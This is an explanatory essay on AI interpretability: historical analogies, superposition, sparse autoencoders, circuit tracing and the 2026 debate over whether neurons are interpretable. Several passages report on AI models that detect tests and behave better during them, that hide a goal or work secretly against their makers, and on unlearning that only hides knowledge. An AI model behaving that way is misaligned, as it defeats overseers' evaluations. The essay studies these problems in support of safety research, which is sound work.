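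Poor understanding of aerodynamics led to worse aircraft. Most wings of the First World War were thin because designers had misread their test data, according to Cambridge University Press's blog. In 1918 Anton Fokker gave his D-VII fighter a thick wing with a blunt front edge, and the plane climbed and manoeuvred better than its rivals.

Later, theory began to come before the technology. Prandtl's work guided the shape of the Spitfire's wing, and in 1935 Adolf Busemann proposed the swept wings that all modern jet airliners have. Engineers could calculate the lift and drag of a supersonic wing in the 1920s, some 20 years before any aircraft flew faster than sound. So technology may come before theory only in a field's early years.

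### Aspirin

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Chemists knew the structure of its molecule but not how it worked in the body, much as engineers can now read every parameter of a network without knowing what it computes. Doctors worked out by experience what dose relieved pain and fever. In 1971, the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling.

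Doctors saw in the 1930s that aspirin could damage the stomach. Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins explained why, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Ignorance of how aspirin worked probably also delayed its use against heart attacks. Around 1950 a Californian doctor, Lawrence Craven, noticed heavy bleeding in patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out, and began to prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks, but few people took notice. Research in the 1970s showed that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough. A 1988 trial of 17,000 patients found that a month of low-dose aspirin after a suspected heart attack cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by nearly a quarter.

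But knowing how aspirin works did not prevent every harm. In the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of children, by comparing sick children with healthy ones. Reported American cases fell from more than 500 in 1980 to a few dozen a year by the end of the decade as parents stopped giving children the drug. Companies used their knowledge of the mechanism to design painkillers that would spare the stomach. Merck launched one of them, Vioxx, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

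Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, but scientists still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Histories of technology tend to focus on cases like steam, where a famous theory followed, and this makes such theories seem more certain to follow than they are.

### Alchemy or engineering?

AI researchers argued about this in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google declared that "Machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but were very poorly understood, according to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). Researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous way to choose between architectures. MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become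 alchemy?* (2018) quotes another Google researcher, François Chollet, who complained of "folklore and magic spells". Rahimi granted that alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but objected to it in systems that affect health care or public debate.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. Criticising the field for lacking a theory was, he wrote, like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and avoid complicated ones until they have practical importance. He also thought the demand for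 theory was dangerous, and compared keeping to methods with a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would succeed.

Two of LeCun's examples support this view less than they seem to. Radio came before information theory, but Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which had predicted them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Nuclear reactors and lasers also came after the physics they depend on.

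In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi hardly disputed the history and agreed that alchemical methods were important because they fix immediate problems. He said the trouble had more to do with teaching than with theory, since newcomers saw entire models working and had no small building blocks to learn from. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems". The following year, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues suggested some practical habits, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. LeCun still objected to the word "alchemy", saying, "It's not alchemy, it's engineering."

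LeCun was right about the order of events. The systems that worry Amodei came out of the practice that Rahimi criticised, and there is still no general theory of why they work. Rahimi's description has also held up. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called deep learning alchemy too, according to VentureBeat. In 2026 Simon and colleagues cited Rahimi's speech and wrote that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They think the mysteries may be deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. Rahimi's worry about the stakes has held up best, because AI is now used for far more than photo-sharing.

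### The argument in 2026

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares AI to the steam engine in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He accepts that nobody truly understands how the most advanced models work, but says "it is not an unprecedented state of affairs", because people knew that steam engines worked long before scientific inquiry produced thermodynamics. Ball thinks mechanistic interpretability could produce a similar theory of neural networks, and he notes that researchers have complete access to them, an advantage most natural scientists lack. But in 2024 he wrote that neural networks might never be perfectly explainable, and he recalls that leading researchers in the field have been pessimistic too.

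Simon and colleagues use the same history to support the search for a theory of training. They note that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines, and that aerodynamics, which grew out of work on aircraft, led to better aircraft and a better understanding of how birds fly. A theory of artificial networks might likewise help explain brains. They answer the complaint that decades of work have not produced such a theory by saying that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades, and that researchers have had powerful networks to study only recently. They still see a risk in the delay, because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

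Ball and Simon's group hope for different kinds of knowledge. A theory of training would resemble Carnot's theory, which covers every possible heat engine and ignores the details of each one. Interpretability research is closer to the Franklin Institute's work on boilers. The difference matters for safety because ignorance about boilers caused the deaths on river steamboats.

### How AI differs from an engine

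People relied on things they could not explain long before AI, so Amodei's "unprecedented" is wrong if it means only that this has never happened before. Aspirin is a clear precedent, and so is farming, which fits his own comparison between training a model and growing a plant. Farmers bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years before Gregor Mendel published the rules of inheritance in 1866.

His claim is stronger if it is about machines. Newcomen lacked a theory of heat, but he knew what every valve and rod in his engine was for, because he had put it there. Engineers who train a network know the learning rule but not what each part of the network does. This difference makes the steam engine a poor comparison, but it doesn't show that networks can't be explained, since people explained aspirin and heredity without starting from a list of parts.

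A more serious difference is how fast the technology changes. Langlois and colleagues note that the western steamboat engine had reached its developed form by the end of the 1830s, so mechanics had decades to improve one design. AI companies replace their models within months. Anthropic published its catalogue of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and released that model's successor the next month. Findings about one model may not apply to the next, so interpretability researchers may have to keep starting again.

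The turnover of models matters less for a theory of training. Aircraft went from wood and fabric at 100 miles an hour to metal fighters at 400 in about 20 years, and aerodynamics kept up because air behaved the same way throughout. Simon and colleagues report that networks of different designs increasingly behave alike as they grow and as engineers settle on common methods. If so, new models add to the existing evidence about training rather than making it obsolete.

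The most serious problem with the analogy is that engines do not react to being tested. The Wright brothers did not understand lift, and the Franklin Institute did not understand boilers when it began, but both could rely on tests because wings and boilers cannot detect that they are being tested. Some AI models can, and may behave better during a test. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Patients often feel better because they expect a treatment to work, so doctors testing a drug do not tell them who received it. This method fails if the subjects can work out what is being hidden from them.

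From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, which suggests that testing under realistic conditions can catch such behaviour. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately and could explain it, while an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anybody knowing.

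The scale of harm from a single failure weakens the analogy with earlier technologies only if AI becomes much more powerful. When the boilers of the steamship Sultana exploded in 1865, between 1,500 and more than 1,800 people died, according to Design World, but the damage was limited to one overloaded ship. An AI company runs many copies of the same model, so a single fault can appear everywhere at once. A flawed drug such as Vioxx also reaches millions of people before anyone notices the flaw. With both the Sultana and Vioxx, society survived the accident and learned from it. Leveson argued in 2004 that as technology becomes more destructive, engineers must put more effort into "preventing the first one".

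Amodei fears AI systems so capable that the first serious accident might be irreversible. If he is right, the history of steam is not reassuring, because people learned to make boilers safe partly through accidents that killed thousands of passengers. Otherwise, AI looks more like the earlier cases, and companies can correct failures as they occur, though explaining why the systems work may still take a long time. Carnot published his theory of heat engines 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Vane explained how aspirin works 72 years after Bayer introduced it. Amodei wants reliable tools for examining advanced AI within ten years.

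## The view that trained networks can be understood in detail

Some researchers think people will one day be able to explain trained networks in detail, partly because networks are easy to experiment on. Researchers can switch off any neuron and run the same input again as often as they like, whereas John Vane had to infer how aspirin works from its effects on living tissue. They also think that training produces parts that each do a recognisable job, and that billions of parameters seem impossible to understand mainly because nobody has divided them into the right parts.

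### Neurons with several meanings

Chris Olah's team, then at OpenAI, turned this belief into testable claims. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that they connect to form circuits, and that different networks develop much the same features and circuits. If the last claim is true, what researchers learn about one model should carry over to its successor, so it matters less that companies replace their models within months.

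The team worked on InceptionV1, a model that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. To find out what a neuron did, they gathered the images on which it fired, meaning that it output a large number, and looked for what the images shared. Often they found a clear common feature, such as a curve at a certain angle. But they found none for one neuron, which responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the research quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

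Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, make a network harder to predict and to change deliberately. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, nobody can tell from its output alone whether a picture shows a cat or a car. An engineer who switches it off to change how the network handles cars will also change how it handles cats.

### How two neurons could hold five concepts

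Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemanticity. According to this hypothesis, a network represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the hypothesis from the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

Astral Codex Ten explains this with five concepts on two neurons. The arithmetic is simplest if the concepts are evenly spaced around a circle. In this example, a neuron's output can be negative.

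| Concept in the input | Neuron A outputs | Neuron B outputs |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A responds to all five concepts and neuron B to four, so each is hard to interpret alone. The next layer of the network can still check for a concept by multiplying the two outputs by the two numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. If the input contains only a dog, the check for dog gives 1, the checks for apple and rain give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. A layer that discards results below 0.35 therefore detects only the dog.

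The scheme fails when certain pairs of concepts appear together. If the input contains a dog and a heart, their rows add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The checks for dog and heart then give 0.19 each, while the check for apple gives 0.62. The network therefore misses the dog and the heart and detects an apple that isn't in the input.

Rarely used concepts can share space because they seldom appear together. If each concept appears in one input in 100, independently of the others, two or more of the five appear together in about one input in 1,000. Even then, half of the possible pairs, such as dog and apple, do no harm because they are neighbours on the circle. If each concept appeared in half of all inputs, two or more would appear together 81 per cent of the time, and the scheme would be useless. Most text mentions neither the Golden Gate Bridge nor boiler explosions, so a language model could save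 many neurons this way. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained tiny artificial networks and found that they did arrange rare concepts in shapes like this pentagon. When the concepts were common, the networks kept as many as they had room for and dropped the rest.

Those experiments proved that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the neurons in large networks. Much of the field came to assume that it does. The five concepts could have gone round the circle in any order, so the fact that neuron A responds the same way to heart and boat means nothing. If the same is true of large networks, studying single neurons would be a waste of time, and researchers would have to separate the concepts first.

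### Separating the concepts

A sparse autoencoder tries to do this without knowing the concepts beforehand. It takes the activations of a group of neurons, written x, and computes a strength for each of a large number of features, f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₘ. No strength can be below zero. Each feature also has a fixed pattern, d₁, d₂ and so on, which plays the part of a row in the table above. The autoencoder adds up the patterns, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the activations:

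x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the patterns, and the parameters that compute the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible over a huge number of inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error, which is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations, summed over all the neurons. The sum in brackets is the total strength of the features, which penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers also fix the length of every pattern, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the patterns long and the strengths tiny.

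Suppose the two neurons output 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder that had learned the five rows could rebuild this perfectly as either apple at strength 1 or dog and heart at strength 1.62 each. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for apple and 0.32 for dog and heart, so training favours apple. This assumes that one cause is likelier than two, so the autoencoder gives the wrong answer whenever a dog and a heart do appear together. The penalty also distorts the strengths a little. In this example the loss is lowest with apple at 0.95, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes. Researchers have to choose λ and the number of features, and nobody knows how many concepts a real network has.

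In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A person rated how well they could interpret its neurons and the features the method found, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic used the method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

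Optimism about this view later faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different maps, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Autoencoders also found neat-looking features in networks with random parameters, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. According to Hyperdimensional, Olah had already warned that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

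### Tracing one answer through a network

Two 2025 Anthropic papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a method for tracing circuits and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

The answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. The researchers tried to determine which explanation was correct.

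1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the numbers going into a layer and predicts the numbers coming out. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons in the calculation.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active.
3. They held fixed the parts of the model that move information from one word to another, so that the effects of the features simply add up. The influence of one feature on another is then its strength times the weight of the connection between them. If the Texas feature has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5.
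4. They threw away the weak connections, grouped features with similar meanings, and drew what was left as a diagram.
5. They went back to the original model and tested the diagram by changing the features in it.

The diagram contained both the route through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used those for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not do this. The explanation was therefore good enough to let the researchers change the model's answers deliberately.

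*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The method also does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, because step 3 holds that part fixed. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the diagram as unexplained error. These studies show that people can explain some steps of some answers in a commercial model, which many had doubted, but they do not come close to explaining the whole model.

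### Marking explanations automatically

Explaining single neurons by hand is also slow. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Someone who spent ten minutes on each, working eight hours a day with no days off, would need about 17 and a half years.

In 2023 Nick Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4, a much stronger model, for this work. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation marked beside each word, and wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron fire. A separate run of GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word of some further text. A program computed the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means the explanation did not help predict the activations.

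Here is the procedure on an invented neuron and a single sentence.

| | The | ship | sank | near | Rome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "ships and shipwrecks" | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "things and places" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.28 |

The score is a fair test of one kind of understanding, because an explanation scores high only if it predicts what the neuron does. A low score is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation or predicted badly from a good one, or the neuron may have no simple meaning. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7 per cent, were interpretable. This result and the median score of 0 in Anthropic's study that year convinced many researchers that the problem lay in the neurons themselves.

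### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata was one of the people it convinced, and he was pessimistic when he left the field. He now works at Goodfire, and on 15 October 2026 he published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field, himself included, had misread its own evidence. It begins with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing they might have in common, and within seconds saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does a car seen from the front at an angle.

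He has evidence for this beyond the neatness of the idea. The same neuron responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes reduce its output. It does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The response to pool tables is what we would expect from a detector of V shapes, but not from a detector of cats and cars. But on 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports. The neuron is therefore evidently not a pure V detector.

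Biologists have made similar mistakes. Velocity Eleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* recounts how, in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent hours trying to make a neuron in a cat's brain respond to spots and other shapes. It finally fired when the edge of a glass slide swept a shadow across the cat's view. A commenter under the forum post on superposition imagined a researcher who had never heard of entropy studying a unit that measures it. Entropy is a physical quantity that rises both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, so the unit would look polysemantic to that researcher.

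A single neuron is weak evidence, so the rest of Cammarata's case matters more. *Zoom In* had described a circuit in which a neuron for cars feeds into a set of neurons for dogs, and had offered it as an example of superposition. The team supposed that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for later use, as the pentagon stores "apple" across A and B. If so, something later in the network should read that combination back out. Cammarata looked and found nothing that does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

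Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, the researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but adopted architectural improvements that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. He could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata's small networks had coarser concepts instead, such as a single neuron for all cars. The larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

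He attributes most of the remaining apparent muddle to a process he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would call the combination arbitrary. In another case, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, these also turned out to be "pr" words.

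The two explanations lead to different research. If unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely appear together, researchers have to separate the concepts with a second network before studying them. If a neuron's meanings are related, researchers can study the neuron directly, and how it changed during training will help explain it.

### What the percentages count

Cammarata's estimate for language models counts neuron poles rather than neurons. Neurons in most recent language models multiply two numbers. One works as a gate, which stays close to zero unless the input suits the neuron, and the other can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the product and adds the result to the running total that passes through the model. A positive product adds the list and a negative one subtracts it, so a neuron can push the model in two opposite directions,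 which are its poles.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
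| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

Qwen3-32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figure for GPT-2 XL in 2026 comes from the Hindustan Times.

The table's figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent do not measure the same thing, as the blogger thezvi, who thinks the work good and important, pointed out in *I Can See Everything*. Some enthusiasts read them as a leap in three years. The two rows on GPT-2 XL show the problem. That network has not changed since 2019, so the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard. In 2023 an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations word by word, while in 2026 a neuron had to have one main meaning, which is easier. Nobody has published how much of the rise comes from the tools and how much from the standard.

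Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look slightly better. A neuron with one job at its positive end and an unrelated job at its negative end counts as two single-job poles, although switching it off would disrupt both jobs. If the two ends were independent and 90 per cent of poles had a single job, about 81 per cent of neurons would have a single job at each end.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and he included a number only because early readers felt lost without one. The share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, because weaker activations tend to involve more loosely related subjects. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. His tool made errors in the other direction, marking some of that neuron's activity as unrelated when the neuron was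 detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the sets he examined closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that the samples were small.

His larger claim is that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part people care about. As in a jigsaw, each neuron understood narrows the possibilities for those around it, and bigger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. He would therefore have AI systems work out all the neurons and then see which take part when a model deceives, rather than search for a single "deception" feature, as someone building Amodei's scan might. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes his forecast that researchers will solve "ambitious interpretability" by the time people need it most, and possibly quite soon. He compared the plan to Sutton's bitter lesson because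 it involves doing something simple on an enormous scale. In the essay he labels this part of the argument highly speculative.

### Objections to the essay

An OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while many specialists were unmoved. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. His concern is reasonable, because a person determined to find a link between "iy" and "do it yourself" can find one between almost any two things. *NeuronScope*, a January 2026 paper, illustrates how much the number of meanings found in a neuron depends on the method. It describes a system of AI agents that breaks a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and groups the similar ones. A version of the system found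 about five meanings per neuron in one layer of a model with eight billion parameters. Cammarata might regard most of those five as variations of a single function.

Nanda's deeper objection is that neurons act together, and knowing part of a neuron's function does not guarantee knowing all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks.

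The three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers supports his view. Each neuron has exactly one job, computing a short sum, so the network would get a perfect score if scored by the share of its neurons that have a single job. But someone who had only descriptions of the three neurons would not know what the network was for.

Small errors in the descriptions also add up. If an answer depended on 100 neurons, and each description had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, all 100 would be right only about 5 per cent of the time. Cammarata's jigsaw comparison is a partial reply, since the descriptions are not independent and a wrong one should conflict with those around it. Only experiments can show how strongly the descriptions constrain one another.

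Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites two other critics in its summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford University, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which applied a similarly strict standard in *AlgZoo*.

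Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right. Cammarata is counting the poles for which someone can name a main function. Hilton means an explanation complete enough to account for the network's behaviour, and even a perfect list of functions would be only a start on that. Cammarata granted in the same report that his result is not a full solution, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

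The remaining 2 to 4 per cent may matter as well. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and therefore some 3.3 million poles, of which 65,000 to 130,000 are unexplained. That matters little for understanding how the model generally works, but it could be enough to hide the kind of deception that someone like Amodei wants to rule out.

### The papers that followed

Critics of the essay asked for the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, and Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at any one moment, and that people can describe them concisely and predict when they fire. They compare neurons with random directions, and they test the descriptions partly by simulation, a return to a stricter kind of standard than the one used for the essay's percentages.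 They allow for exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally fires for tornadoes. Goodfire gains if customers believe that networks can be understood, so it matters whether outside researchers get similar results.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. They used neurons directly to trace circuits. If this holds generally, researchers can do without the sparse autoencoder, a second network that adds its own assumptions about which patterns of activity belong together.

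The most useful support came from Anthropic, whose researchers had done more than anyone to popularise autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November 2026 from the company's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases what it adds to the output is the name "John". The automated description of when it fires, a type of description that descends from the 2023 project, did not mention John.

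Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still mean different things in different sentences. By moving outputs from one layer to another, they also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

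In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons. They report that neurons chosen for their meaning steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, although classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text. They also studied methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Developers sometimes judge these methods by whether the model fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although external tests alone would have suggested that it was gone. Neurons helped them see how it was hidden.

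Anthropic's main interpretability team still studies features. In May 2026 its journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, published a note by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner on why strengthening some features changes a model's behaviour while strengthening others does little. They found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether strengthening it will have much effect. The editors ask readers to treat such notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

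The journal also published a longer paper in 2026 about a kind of workspace inside Claude. Boykey Sidley (2026), in the newspaper column *Crossed Wires*, described the workspace as an unplanned "mental workspace" that had emerged in the model. Even an accurate census of neurons might not have revealed it, because many parts of the network form it together.

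## The view that partial understanding is enough

Neel Nanda's doubts about Cammarata's essay come from his broader view that people will probably never fully understand a large network and do not need to. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", according to the excerpts in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He saw no realistic way for interpretability to give the robust guarantees that some people want. As his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised it, Nanda hopes instead that picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time will help people muddle through, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

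Taken literally, that standard would allow a tool to miss about one in five occurrences of a concept. Nanda therefore shares Amodei's doubt that anyone can now rule out harmful behaviour, but he expects incomplete tools to make such behaviour less likely.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team had given up on reverse-engineering and would instead work on specific problems that people need to solve for very powerful AI to turn out well.

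The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards fully explaining networks. Most existing tools also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, because the models were large, acted as agents in complicated settings and reasoned at length. As models became more capable, researchers could test some worries that had been hypothetical. The team thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, which left little time for research that might never prove useful.

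It had also found that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features, and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered, or how small the error had to be before an autoencoder gave reliable information about a model.

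The team now measures progress with proxy tasks. They first choose a real goal, which they call a North Star, such as detecting a model that is secretly working against its makers. They cannot test this directly, because the models they worry about do not exist yet. So they pick a task with a clear result on today's models, such as finding a goal that colleagues have deliberately hidden in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the real goal. A bad one can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made of such admissions but miss any competent liar.

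### Probes against sparse autoencoders

The experiment that did most to sour the team on sparse autoencoders compared them with a much simpler tool, the probe. To build a probe, researchers collect examples that have some property and examples that lack it, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run all of them through the model and record the activations, a₁ to aₙ. Then they look for weights, w₁ to wₙ, that make this sum high when the property is present and low when it is absent:

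score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

One way to get the probe's weights is to subtract each neuron's average output on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Suppose two neurons output 4 and 1 on average for harmful requests, and 1 and 3 for harmless ones. The differences are 3 and −2, so the probe multiplies the first neuron's output by 3 and the second's by −2, then adds the results. The average harmful request scores 12 − 2 = 10 and the average harmless one scores 3 − 6 = −3. A new request that produces outputs of 3 and 2 scores 9 − 4 = 5, which is above the midpoint of 3.5, so the probe marks it as harmful.

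This shows that the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the pattern of differences to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Subtracting half the pattern from activations of 3 and 2 gives 1.5 and 3, which scores −1.5. If the model now treats the request as harmless, the pattern affects its behaviour.

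In early 2025 the team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in one collection of users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request that the collection did not include. The team had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to beat an ordinary probe on this unfamiliar material. Features are supposed to stand for concepts, so such a classifier should respond to harm itself and ignore quirks of the training examples.

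The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single feature could not even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests, and retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harm. Autoencoders gave similarly poor results when researchers used them to make models forget knowledge, and the team cut back its work on them.

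This task favored the probe because people can easily write and label harmful requests. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of a capable model plotting against its makers. Autoencoders need no labels, and the team still rates them highly for finding things nobody thought to look for. For instance, they had been used to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

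### The simplest method first

The team also adopted a rule it calls method minimalism. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and try more elaborate ones only when these fail.

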